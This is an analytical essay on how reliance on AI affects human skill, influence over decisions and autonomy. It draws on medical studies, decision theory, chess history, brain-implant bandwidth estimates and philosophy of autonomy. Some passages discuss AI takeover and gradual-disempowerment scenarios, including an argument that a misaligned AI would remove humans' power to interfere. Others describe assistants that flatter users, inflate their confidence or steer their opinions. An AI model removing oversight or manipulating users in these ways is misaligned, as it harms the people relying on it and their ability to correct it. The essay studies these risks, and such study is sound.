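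That explanation fits the Japanese evidence less well. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a centre that had AI in half its examination rooms for three years, so its doctors also kept moving between working with and without it. In 4,712 matched examinations, unaided detection did not decline, and the doctors who were already good at it improved. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out that the study covered a single centre and that its researchers included developers of the software.

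The Polish result is therefore an early warning that two later studies have neither confirmed nor ruled out. The margin of error for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall from 28 to roughly 23 per cent, which is nearly as large as the Polish one.

### A model of fading skill

Since nobody has followed AI users for decades, a simple model can help in thinking about where gradual loss might end. The one below is an illustration with invented numbers. Let S be a person's skill, from 0 for none to 1 for complete mastery, and let u be the share of the work she does unaided. Practice adds skill, more slowly as there is less left to learn, and forgetting removes it:

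dS/dt = a·u·(1 − S) − d·S

Here a is the speed of learning, d is the speed of forgetting, and u is the share of the work a person does herself. Skill settles where learning and forgetting balance, at S = a·u/(a·u + d). With a = 1 and d = 0.25 per year, someone who does all the work herself settles at 0.80. If she hands four-fifths of it to an AI, her skill falls towards 0.44.

The first reductions in practice have little effect on her skill. Halving her practice lowers it only from 0.80 to 0.67, while going from 20 per cent to 5 per cent lowers it from 0.44 to 0.17. A trainee who starts from zero with the same AI also ends up at 0.44, so in this model deskilling and never-skilling eventually lead to the same skill level. Both are reversible. If the experienced worker goes back to full practice, she returns towards 0.80 faster than she fell.

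This can change if people practise less *because* their skill has fallen. They may avoid what they do badly, or an employer may let only the most competent staff work unaided. A weak effect of this kind makes little difference. If practice equals skill (u = S), for example, anyone who starts with some skill still ends up at a skill level of 0.75. A tipping point requires practice to fall more sharply as skill declines.

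Suppose the worker does everything herself as long as her skill is at least 0.6, but below that she stops trusting herself and gives the AI four-fifths of the work. Her skill then settles at 0.80 if it starts at 0.6 or higher, and at 0.44 if it starts lower. If her firm makes her use the AI for four-fifths of her work for a year and then lets her choose, her skill is 0.67 and she recovers. If the firm makes her do so for two years, her skill is 0.59, and it keeps falling even though nobody is making her use the AI.

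### The Jolakoski model

Jolakoski and colleagues apply similar reasoning to thinking in general. Their model has two human abilities, fluid intelligence (X), which is reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and crystallized intelligence (Y), which is accumulated knowledge and skill. Each supports the other. Without AI they change as follows:

dX/dt = μx + βx·X + γxy·Y

dY/dt = μy + βy·Y + γyx·X

The μ terms are constant inputs. The β terms describe how each ability affects its own growth or decline, and the γ terms describe how much each ability contributes to the other. AI changes the β and γ terms by an amount ω·H. The sign of ω determines whether AI helps or harms, and H rises from 0 towards 1 as machine capability increases relative to human ability. Depending on the values of ω, both abilities improve, both decline, or one improves while the other declines.

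Usually the abilities settle at a new level. In two cases the model has a bifurcation, a point where a small change in conditions alters which resting levels exist or whether they are stable. In the saddle-node bifurcation, AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge until the stable resting level meets an unstable one and both disappear. Knowledge then keeps falling because it has no positive level to settle at. As that point approaches, people take longer and longer to recover from small setbacks. If AI weakens only this link, its full effect must be at least 1.234 times the link's original strength to cause the collapse, which is more than enough to cancel the link.

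The other case is a Hopf bifurcation, in which a steady level gives way to a repeating cycle. Here AI makes accumulated knowledge a substitute for fresh reasoning. As knowledge grows, people reason less, which later reduces their knowledge and allows reasoning to recover. In the example given, one cycle takes 31.5 years, and fluid intelligence never rises above 42.6 on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. This is hard to take as a forecast about real people, and Jolakoski and colleagues present it only as a structural possibility.

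They know of no record of people using AI over many years that would let them estimate the strength of its effects, so they chose values and varied them. Irreversible decline is therefore their hypothesis, not a finding. Even in the model, the decline is irreversible only while the AI remains. With AI's influence set to zero, the equations have a single stable resting point, and both abilities would rise back to it.

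Better data may take a while, at least from AI researchers. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on risks to cognition or mental health, and none on deskilling.

### Does a lost skill matter if the tool is always there?

Many skills have disappeared without much harm. A surgeon who removes gallbladders through keyhole incisions may hardly ever have done it through a large one, as her older colleagues did. Her patients generally recover faster. If she did open operations just to stay in practice, some patients would have a worse operation.

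AI in colonoscopy may be a similar case. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) covers more than 334,000 examinations at American veterans' hospitals. At hospitals that installed AI, the share of examinations in which doctors found adenomas rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent, while at hospitals without it the share fell slightly. Patients at the hospitals with AI have little reason to care how well their doctors would do without it.

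But surgeons sometimes have to abandon a keyhole operation and open the patient up, usually because something has gone wrong. They then need the old skill urgently, though a hospital can manage if a few of its surgeons have kept it. A tool may also replace less of the skill than it seems to. Colonoscopy software, for example, can mark a growth only if the doctor has steered the camera to it. The owner of a tool also controls the terms on which it stays available, so a firm whose engineers can no longer work without a particular AI cannot easily refuse a higher price or an unwelcome change in what the AI does.

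The objection is weakest where people need the skill to judge the tool. A doctor who can no longer recognize a flat, pale adenoma won't know that the software has missed one, and the patient may not find out for years. Similarly, an engineer who can't find errors in code can't check an AI's claim that there are none. But a surgeon doesn't need to be good at open surgery to see whether her patients recover from keyhole surgery, and a driver who has forgotten how to read a map still knows whether she has reached her sister's house.

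People may be able to leave a task to AI and keep only the skill of judging the result, but they may need to do the task themselves to learn that skill. Shen and Tamkin partly accept that some skills can be given up. They expect that, as AI coding tools spread, remembering the exact form of commands will matter less than designing whole systems. Their quiz tested whether people could understand code and find its faults. It had no code-writing questions, because they did not want scores to depend on syntax errors that an AI or a web search can easily correct. The programmers in their study who were best at finding errors had worked without AI, and they had probably learned by making errors.

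## How much a person still decides in a joint system

A clerk who signs every claim an AI approves can still have the authority to refuse. Her influence is the share of cases in which a different judgement from her would have changed the outcome, and it is a rough measure of her agency within that one kind of task. If she signs without opening the files, her influence is zero, because the firm would have paid each claim whatever she thought of it. It is also zero if she reads every file carefully but her objections go to a manager who always sides with the AI.

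A person's influence depends on whether her judgment could change the outcome, not on how often she disagrees with the AI. If a reviewer reads 200 claims, has the final say and rejects only one, she still has complete influence, because any of the other 199 would have gone the other way if she had judged it differently. Political scientists measure power on a committee in a similar way, by counting the votes in which one member could have changed the result by switching sides.

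A person can do well in a joint system without having any influence over its decisions. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures disempowerment as what someone could have achieved alone minus what she achieves with an AI's advice, both valued by the goals she started with. A clerk who never overruled an excellent AI would show no disempowerment on this index, even though her influence would be zero. Critics of merging worry mainly about who decides, so influence is closer to what concerns them.

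### The best way to combine judgements

How much influence should a person have, if the aim is simply to get the right answer? Suppose several judges, some human and one an AI, vote on a yes-or-no question. Each judge is right with a known probability p. Yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and a wrong yes is as bad as a wrong no. The judges also err independently, so that one judge's mistake on a case doesn't make the others more likely to be wrong about it. (Real people and AIs may well share errors.)

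The best rule is to pick whichever answer is more probable given the votes. If the true answer is yes, the probability of seeing a particular set of votes is p for each judge who said yes, multiplied by 1 − p for each who said no. If the true answer is no, the two swap places. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the odds in favour of yes:

odds = (product of p/(1 − p) over the yes voters) ÷ (product of p/(1 − p) over the no voters)

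Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

ln(odds) = (sum of ln(p/(1 − p)) over the yes voters) − (sum of ln(p/(1 − p)) over the no voters)

Each judge gets a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the judge's probability of being right, and the side with the larger total wins. Someone who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), as did Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman in a 1984 publication. A later paper by Nitzan and Paroush, *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, sets out when the best rule is a simple majority and when it is to follow one expert alone.

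An AI that is right 95 per cent of the time has a weight of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. A person who is right 80 per cent of the time has a weight of 1.39. If everyone who votes against the AI is a person of this kind, the result is as follows:

| People against the AI | Their total weight | Chance that the AI is right | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 83% | The AI's |
| 2 | 2.77 | 54% | The AI's |
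| 3 | 4.16 | 23% | The people's |

Three people working with this AI change the verdict when they agree. Two who agree come close but do not change it, and one person alone never changes it.

On a panel of three people and the AI, each person's vote is decisive only when the other two people have both voted against the AI, which happens in 7 per cent of cases. The AI's vote is decisive in 48 per cent. The people still improve the panel's accuracy, which is 96.8 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for the AI alone. If the AI improved to 99 per cent, it would take four people to outvote it, and at 99.9 per cent it would take five. A large enough group can therefore keep some influence over a very accurate AI for quite a while, as long as its members judge independently, but a lone user cannot.

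### What gives one person a say

A lone user decides more when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose that for a company selling medicine, shipping a bad batch is 30 times as bad as scrapping a good one. The company should ship a batch only if the odds that it is safe are better than 30 to 1, which requires a total weight above ln(30), or 3.40. The AI's approval adds only 2.94, which isn't enough. If a pharmacist who is right 80 per cent of the time also approves, the total is 4.33 and the batch ships. If she objects, the total is 1.56 and it doesn't. She therefore decides every case in which the AI recommends shipping, although neither she nor the AI has become more accurate.

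She can also gain influence if she is more accurate when she feels certain. Suppose she is right 98 per cent of the time in the fifth of cases where she feels certain, and about 75 per cent of the time in the rest. Her average is still 80 per cent, but her weight when she feels certain is 3.89, more than the AI's. If all mistakes are again equally bad, the best rule lets her decide those cases, which raises her influence from zero to 20 per cent and the pair's accuracy from 95 to 95.6 per cent. Dietrich proved in *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* that a similar rule holds when people supply a degree of belief instead of a bare vote.

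This works only if her certainty is a reliable sign that she is right. If she is right only 80 per cent of the time when she feels certain, letting her decide those cases lowers the pair's accuracy to 92 per cent. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, access to a chatbot made people more confident, even though the chatbot was often wrong. An AI that inflates its user's confidence in this way could make that confidence a worse guide to when she should overrule the AI.

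Private information is one good reason to feel certain. A clerk who has telephoned a claimant may know that he was abroad on the day of the accident, while the AI has only the form. On claims like that she may almost always be right, whatever her overall accuracy. But once she types up the call, the AI can use it too, and her influence on the decision may drop back to zero, even though the firm would have got the case wrong without her.

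The formula doesn't apply to goals, because it assumes that the question has a correct answer which everyone is trying to find. The driver visiting her sister still decides where the car goes, even though the device picks every turn. An AI might predict her wishes correctly 95 per cent of the time, but that doesn't entitle it to outvote her about them, because the right answer changes if she changes her mind.

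A person has the least influence when the goal is fixed, both kinds of error are equally bad, and the machine has all the information the person has. Chess comes very close to meeting all three conditions.

### Chess after 1998

In June 1998, in León, Spain, Garry Kasparov, the world's top-rated player, tried out a format he called Advanced Chess. He and his opponent, Veselin Topalov, could each consult a computer during the game. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, but the match with them ended 3–3. Kasparov wrote in his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

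The same essay describes a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had machines. Kasparov attributed their success to how they worked with the computers, because they knew which positions to examine more deeply and which program to trust in each. Human judgement clearly made a difference to the result at that time.

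Human help probably stopped making much difference to chess computers in the middle of the 2010s. Kevin Kelly reported in Wired that in a 2014 tournament open to both, human-computer teams won 53 games and computers playing alone won 42. In 2017 a program playing without human help won a similar tournament, the Ultimate Challenge. Correspondence chess still lets people use computers and think for days about a move, and nearly all top-level games now end in draws. A person can still choose an opening or decide which lines the program should examine for longer, but overruling a modern program on a particular move will usually make the position worse.

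### Human-AI teams in experiments

Chess might be a special case. The largest survey of a wider range of tasks is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. They pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. They were looking for complementarity, where a human and an AI together do better than either alone.

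On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI, and to make the result worse when the AI was better. Teams also did relatively better at creating things, such as text or images, than at making decisions.

Most of these experiments tested systems older than ChatGPT, but newer comparisons in medicine show a similar pattern with a stronger model. In a trial that Goh and colleagues published in late 2024, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, and those with only their usual resources scored 74 per cent. Access to GPT-4 barely improved the doctors' scores, even though GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

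A better procedure can recover much of that loss. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues had clinicians and an AI assess a case separately, and the AI then set out where the two assessments agreed and differed. Clinicians scored about 85 per cent if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 per cent if they gave their own first, against 75 per cent with ordinary resources. The AI alone scored about 90 per cent, so the clinicians did not clearly add anything to it.

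Written cases put doctors at a disadvantage because everything relevant is on the page, so the doctor has no information the AI lacks. At a bedside, she might notice that a patient is hiding how much he drinks. The trials are therefore good evidence about how doctors read case notes but weaker evidence about medicine as a whole. They still suggest that giving a person the final say is a poor way to improve an accurate AI, unless that person has information the AI lacks or can tell when it is likely to be wrong.

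### Would a faster connection help?

Musk attributes people's weak position to how slowly they communicate. In his interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he estimated that a person's output averages less than one bit per second over a whole day, where a bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. He thought implants might reach a million bits per second in about five years.

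Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that the brain, not the fingers, limits how much information people can act on per second. They count only information that matters to the task. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten letters a second, but English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the rate is about 10 bits per second. Speaking is hardly faster by the same calculation. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded first study it for about five and a half seconds and take in 65 bits, or roughly 12 per second. The senses collect about a billion bits per second, but nearly all of it has no effect on what the person does.

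Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so he could just use a telephone. They think people feel that their inner life is richer than what they can express because they mistake being able to do any of a thousand things in the next second for doing them all at once.

The figure of 10 bits per second is a rough estimate. Zheng and Meister list rates from about 5 bits per second for memorizing binary digits up to 50 for recognizing objects, with speech at 39 by another method of counting. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, an article from the implant company Paradromics, puts the bottleneck at less than 50. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, adds that all these measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so they don't rule out a faster inner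 stream of plans that an implant could tap. To reach a megabit per second, that stream would have to run at 20,000 times the top rate in Zheng and Meister's range.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 evenly balanced yes-or-no decisions a second on a person's behalf. At 10 bits per second she could settle at most 1 per cent of them, and at 50 bits per second 5 per cent. If the AI became ten times faster, her share would fall to a tenth of what it was. The pseudonymous writer niplav argues more generally in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* that an implant speeds people up by a fixed factor, and that further progress in AI can cancel that gain.

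A person doesn't need much bandwidth to set a goal. Choosing one of a thousand destinations takes about ten bits, which a person can process in about a second by Zheng and Meister's estimate. They similarly suggest that paralysed people who can speak could direct a robot with a few words if it predicted their most likely requests. A person can therefore set the aims over a slow connection, but couldn't supervise every step even over a fast one.

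An implant could also become faster in a way that reduces its user's influence. Jiang points out that a sensitive enough device would detect words she is only considering, and movements she prepares and then cancels. A system that acted on these signals would respond very quickly, but it would be acting before she had made up her mind. If it waited for her to confirm, it would be limited to her speed again. Jiang expects better implants to bring real gains, especially for people whose bodies no longer carry out their intentions, but expects confirmation to become the bottleneck as the devices improve.

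Another difficulty is that a faster link between a person and an AI does not make the AI pursue what people want, which is the goal of alignment. niplav argues that an AI with different aims would have a reason to remove the human's power to interfere, and that an implant able to write to the brain might give it the means. On the other hand, someone with an implant might be able to follow an AI's reasoning as it happened and object in time, or give it much more detailed information about what she values. After collecting the arguments, niplav rated the value of implant research for alignment about one and a half times higher than before, but still preferred other approaches. That seems fair, since a fast link would be useful if the AI already did what its user wanted but could be dangerous if it didn't.

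### Leaving every choice to the human

Designers can leave the AI nothing to decide, rather than try to make the person faster. A group of AI safety researchers proposed this in 2023 under the name "cyborgism". They wanted to use language models to speed up alignment research without building autonomous agents, which they regarded as the main danger. They preferred base models, which are trained only to continue a text, with no further training as assistants. Such a model predicts what comes next without steering towards a result of its own, so the aims would have to come from the person.

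Their main example was Loom, a program in which the user writes an opening and the model produces several continuations, shown as branches of a tree. The user can pick one, edit it, ask for more or go back to an earlier fork. One of the proposers had worked like this for months, sometimes with a dozen continuations on the screen, and reported that they could steer a text almost anywhere without writing a word. Seeing many versions side by side also made it obvious how arbitrary each one was, which gives the user some protection against being swayed too much by any of them.

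By this measure, the user's influence is very high, because nearly every choice changes all the text that follows. A choice among twelve branches can carry up to 3.6 bits, so a few choices a second would reach the maximum rate at which Zheng and Meister think a person can convey information. But the model writes the branches, and one reader objected that it also steers the text by producing these twelve continuations and not others. The user is in a similar position to the driver who chooses freely among restaurants that have all paid to be on her screen. Another critic said that nobody knows how to tell whether a person is still in control of the "cyborg" she has become part of. Someone else in the same discussion thought that, if this went wrong, the person and the model would probably develop goals that neither had separately.

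The more practical objection is speed. If the human has to do a tenth of the work, the pair can be at most ten times as fast as the human alone, however fast the model becomes (Amdahl's law). An agent that does all the work doesn't have this limit, so people who insist on making every choice will tend to lose to people who don't. The proposers conceded that their evidence was mostly anecdotal. They also saw that a record of the user's choices would be excellent data for training an AI to make those choices instead.

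Cyborgism may still suit work where quality matters more than speed, or where the person discovers what she wants as she works, as a novelist might. It is much harder to defend as a general way of keeping people in charge, because it does nothing to stop a competitor from handing the choices to the AI.

### Institutions that need people

Competition could reduce people's influence far beyond their own jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that before people have to compete with autonomous AIs, they will compete with teams of people and AIs. If such teams win business because they are quick and cheap, but their work reflects human values less well than that of people working without AI, then a growing share of important work will drift away from those values, even though every team still includes a human.

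Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument to the economy, culture and the state. They say that people keep these systems serving human interests explicitly, through votes, boycotts, strikes and choices about what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought to work at all. They think the implicit influence is more important. Governments need taxpayers, so they have a reason to keep citizens educated and productive. They also need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. If AI does the work and staffs the security forces, and taxes come from its owners' profits, this implicit influence disappears, and the explicit influence weakens because people have less labour and cooperation to withhold.

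The best evidence Kulveit and colleagues offer is the rentier state, a country that lives largely on oil or similar income. Governments of these countries depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them. The comparison has limits, since oil states still need human police and officials. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that a state run by AI would need even those people less, making it a more extreme case than any that has existed.

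Human disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people make a shrinking share of the decisions, though they may live comfortably, even better than now. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Either can happen without an AI seizing power, because companies and governments that keep humans in charge lose ground to those that do not. Repairing one system can also strain another. If the state taxes AI profits and gives everyone an income, it protects people from poverty but leaves them dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

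*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a published reply, accepts much of this but disputes the conclusion. It points out that when wages disappear, income goes to the human owners of capital. If AIs do what their owners want, most people may still lose power, but to a small number of other people. The reply puts the chance that all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI at about a tenth of the chance of either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It also argues that handing decisions to an aligned AI could be good, since humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that a gradual process leaves time to respond.

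The objection about ownership is strong, because it is hard to see why the leaders of a few governments and companies, with honest and highly capable AI advisers, would let themselves become irrelevant. But people can keep formal power after losing their influence. The British monarch still has to approve every law, but none has refused since 1708, and one who refused today would probably lose the power to refuse rather than stop the law. An owner who approves whatever her AI proposes could end up in the same position. The example doesn't show that people lose power without noticing, however, since English kings knew they were losing it and Charles I was executed in the struggle.

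The reply is little comfort to anyone who is not an owner or a leader. In the future it describes, a few people have nearly all the influence, and an ordinary citizen could have about as little as in a future where nobody has much.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different criticism, that such scenarios leave out resistance. In them, each loss of influence leads to further losses with little opposition. Jedlička thinks this unlikely, because people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened, and may organize against AI long before it can replace them. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they answer that those who profit from AI would use their growing wealth to influence politics and opinion. Neither side can settle this by argument. Strikes and mass refusals have often worked because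 employers and governments needed the people who took part, so resistance has its best chance while employers and governments still need people.

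## When relying on AI takes away autonomy and when it does not

Someone who takes her opinions from the software that advises her may have lost her autonomy, even if she has the final say over a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes autonomy, which concerns whether people's desires are authentically theirs, from freedom, which concerns whether they can act on those desires.

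Suppose a hospital nurse has two job offers, one as a senior nurse on her own ward and the other reviewing treatment claims for a health insurer, with higher pay and no night shifts. After a week of indecision, she describes both jobs to an AI assistant and asks it to choose. It picks the insurer and gives four reasons, and she accepts that offer the same evening. She has used her agency, since she would still be on the ward if she had ignored the answer. Whether she acted autonomously depends on which account of autonomy is right and on facts about her that may not appear in the conversation.

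### Whose choice was it?

Harry Frankfurt held that people act autonomously when they wholeheartedly identify with the desire that moves them. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of that craving, and Frankfurt called the wish about the craving a second-order desire. Suppose a nurse leaves her patients for a job with regular hours and better pay because an AI assistant suggested it. On Frankfurt's account, the choice is hers if she thinks it over and is content to be someone who puts regular hours and money first, but not if she wishes she were not the sort of person who leaves patients for money.

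Gerald Dworkin gave a similar account, but applied it to a person's life rather than to single acts. He defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept or change them in light of higher-order values. Handing over one decision hardly affects that capacity. The nurse's autonomy would be in doubt if she had handed over so many decisions that she no longer examined what she wanted.

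An assistant that has talked to a person every day for two years may have shaped both her desire and her approval of it. To test that approval, she would need a third-order judgement, which the assistant could also have shaped, and so on without end. Frankfurt's later answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, was that the series can stop when a person is satisfied with her motives and feels no "restlessness or resistance" towards them. This is an awkward place to stop if the assistant flatters her, because flattery produces satisfaction.

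John Christman looks instead at how the desire came about. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the process that formed it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it. Suppose the insurer pays the assistant's maker for every recruit. If the nurse would have objected on learning this, her desire fails Christman's test, even if she is content with it. If the assistant only asked about her back pain and her children's school hours and took her answers into account, she would probably have no objection. In practice, she can rarely find out why a commercial assistant gave the answer it did. Some process also formed her readiness to object, so it is unclear whether Christman's test avoids the regress.

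Other philosophers think that reflection alone is never enough for autonomy, and add conditions about a person's circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes two such accounts. Susan Brison requires a wide enough range of significant options, and Marina Oshana requires "de facto power and authority" over the choices that direct one's life. If the assistant had screened forty vacancies and shown the nurse only two, these accounts would count that against her autonomy, though she might feel the same. A narrow range of options can also change what people want. In Jon Elster's example, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides he never wanted them. A nurse who hears every week that ward work has no future may stop wanting it in much the same way.

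Stronger theories of autonomy rule out certain choices because of their content, so that nobody can autonomously prefer to be subservient. Someone who wants an AI assistant to run her whole life would therefore not be choosing autonomously, but neither would a monk who freely vows obedience. Critics object that these theories reserve autonomy for ways of life that their supporters approve of.

Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar edited a well-known collection on relational autonomy, the view that social relationships shape people's capacity to govern themselves. Parents, teachers and friends help people develop that capacity, so needing others does not in itself destroy it. Talking to her sister, or to an assistant, might have helped the nurse discover what she wanted, so deciding alone would not necessarily have made her more autonomous. But some relationships stunt the capacity, and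 an assistant that always supplied the answer might do so too. Mackenzie has also argued that autonomy has several dimensions, so the nurse might have plenty of options but little confidence in her own judgement.

Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife is a hard case for many of these accounts. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job and tends not to form interests of her own. She seems wholehearted about this, so Frankfurt's account appears to make her autonomous, a conclusion many feminist philosophers reject. Andrea Westlund proposes that people can autonomously commit to a subordinate role if they are answerable for the commitment, meaning that they can respond when asked to justify it. This gives a fairly practical test for the nurse when her sister asks why she left the ward. The decision looks like her own if she says that the nights were ruining her health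 and has a reply when her sister points out that senior nurses mostly work days. It doesn't look like her own if she can only say that the assistant recommended it.

The test can fail because people can explain choices they never made. Cavalli's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* describes experiments at Lund University in which people chose the face they found most attractive and the experimenters then handed them a different one. Most didn't notice and explained why they had chosen it. The nurse could repeat the assistant's four reasons, so her sister would learn more by asking about something the assistant didn't mention.

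Under all of these accounts, the nurse can use an assistant without losing autonomy. The accounts differ most on the user who is content but was made so in an objectionable way. Christman's account seems the most useful for that case, because a company can make users content more easily than it can get them to approve of how it did so.

### Dependence, deference and subordination

A person can depend on something without deferring to it, as a diabetic depends on insulin to stay alive. Deference means adopting someone else's judgement in place of one's own, as a patient does when he takes the tablets his doctor recommends. Subordination means being under someone's direction, so that their wishes determine what one does. A soldier who carries out an order he thinks stupid is subordinate to his officer but doesn't defer to her judgement. A courier whose dispatch software sets his route may be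 in the same position if he knows a quicker way and isn't allowed to take it.

The nurse depends on her assistant if she can no longer compare two contracts without it, and she defers to it if she accepts its verdict on the jobs. She is subordinate only if the assistant, or the company behind it, can decide where she works whether or not she agrees. *Who's in Charge?* similarly treats neither deference nor losing a skill as disempowering in itself. Children properly defer to their parents, and a sailor who switches from steering by the stars to satellite navigation loses a skill but is no less able to live by his values. Losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see their situation accurately, to sense what matters to them or to act on it.

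People who defer to AI for years may lose the skill and become dependent, and people who depend on a service can't easily refuse its new terms. But a claim that an AI user is on her way to subordination needs evidence of each of these steps, not just of dependence.

An argument in Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) suggests that dependence and subordination are harder to separate than this. Hegel imagined a struggle between two people in which one gives in and becomes the other's servant. The servant gains a sense of independence by working on things, while the master only consumes what the servant makes. Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, follows Alexandre Kojève's reading, in which the master is effectively enslaved too, because he can achieve nothing without the servant's work. Green thinks AI is turning people into "enslaved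 masters", who choose goals but can't reach them unaided. He expects their goals to get worse as well, since recommendations and nudges can change what people want.

As it stands, the argument applies too broadly. Noland Arbaugh, the first Neuralink patient, relies on other people and a device for nearly everything he does, but it would be strange to call him their slave. Hegel's master also still gives the orders, and he becomes subordinate only if the servant can stop work and set a price. A company that provides AI can do both, so the argument applies better to the company than to the machine.

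Green accepts that people can safely depend on fire and electricity, but he thinks depending on something else for intelligence is different. His best support for this is probably his point that people find out what they want partly by trying to get it. The nurse knows how much she dislikes night shifts because she has worked hundreds of them. Someone who only ever stated goals and received results would have less experience to draw on when choosing the next goal. But doing everything oneself can also narrow one's goals, as Licklider found when he noticed that he was choosing problems by how much clerical work they involved.

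### Doctors, maps and assistants

People already defer to doctors on matters they can't check. *Who's in Charge?* grants that this creates a potential for disempowerment, because a doctor controls the prescription and much of what the patient understands about her illness. Medical ethics limits that potential by making the patient's consent and interests central, and a patient who has doubts can see another doctor. There is less need for a code of ethics with maps, because everyone who buys a particular map gets the same one, and a driver who follows a mistake in it will soon discover the error.

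An old objection to worries about AI is that people had the same worries about writing. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that people who rely on written words will become forgetful. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* that writing took over only memory and the calculator only arithmetic, whereas AI can take over judgement. Calculators were not designed to keep people using them, but many AI companies profit when people use their products for longer. An assistant that remembers its user also learns more about her with each exchange, while she gets less practice at the task. The paper offers a theory without new data, and it compares AI with tools rather than with human advisers. A doctor or a financial adviser also supplies judgement, knows the client personally and may earn more if the client keeps coming back.

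A clearer difference between AI assistants and human advisers is scale. A careers adviser who favours insurance companies too much affects a few hundred people, but a slight bias in an assistant with hundreds of millions of users could shift a labour market without any user noticing anything odd in the advice. A user can ask a friend for a second opinion, but it won't be independent if the friend consults the same assistant.

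Human advisers also have positions of their own that people can allow for. The nurse knows that her sister wants her to stay nearby, and discounts her sister's advice accordingly. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou point out in *The Intercepted Self* that an AI assistant has no such position and exists only in relation to its user's circumstances. They also expect assistants to anticipate what people want, for instance by picking a dish at a new restaurant, which would give users fewer occasions to form and state a wish. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) observe in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that fluent language leads people to treat a chatbot as a friend or a trusted expert. If the chatbot's mistakes are unlike a friend's or an expert's, people's habits for judging human advice may mislead them.

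Advice about how to live is especially hard to check. A driver can tell whether directions got her to her sister's house, but a nurse who leaves the ward for an insurance job on an AI assistant's advice will never know how staying would have turned out. If the new job is tolerable, she will probably conclude that the assistant chose well. She could ask it for such advice all her life without learning how often it was wrong.

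### Gains and losses in the evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes autonomy as a capacity for self-rule. This requires that a person's values are really her own and that she can act on them. Both require competence, meaning that she can understand her situation, plan and control herself.

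Much of the evidence of harm concerns competence. In a randomized experiment, 2,784 people labelling data with AI help corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. A survey of 666 people found that heavier users rated their own critical thinking lower, but it can't show which came first. Bengio and colleagues also cite the fall in unaided tumour detection among Polish doctors, but they say research on how AI use affects thinking skills is at an early stage. In another of their examples, which bears directly on autonomy, people wrote with a chatbot that favoured one side of an issue, and both the text and the writers' own opinions moved towards that side.

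The same review has evidence that AI widens what people can choose and do. It can make medicine and science easier for the public to understand, and help people with opposing views have a constructive discussion. Chatbots built for mental health support produce small to moderate improvements in depression and are available at any hour. These are gains in autonomy on accounts of autonomy that require real options. The nurse's assistant might explain a pension scheme, find a vacancy she did not know about, or let her rehearse asking for a raise. Such help probably matters most to people who could not afford a lawyer or a careers coach.

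More help from AI doesn't necessarily improve people's lives. *Who's in Charge?* cites two randomized trials of sustained conversations with AI, led by Hannah Kirk and Lennart Luettgau. Neither found a discernible long-term benefit to psychological health or well-being, though Luettgau's team found that people readily followed the AI's personal advice.

Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence on autonomy limited. Researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in interactions with AI, little access to real conversations and few long-term studies. Findings on AI companions, which are chatbots designed for emotional engagement, conflict. Some studies link heavy use to greater loneliness, while others find less loneliness or no measurable effect. The review describes the idea that individual losses of autonomy could add up to a wider social breakdown as "highly speculative".

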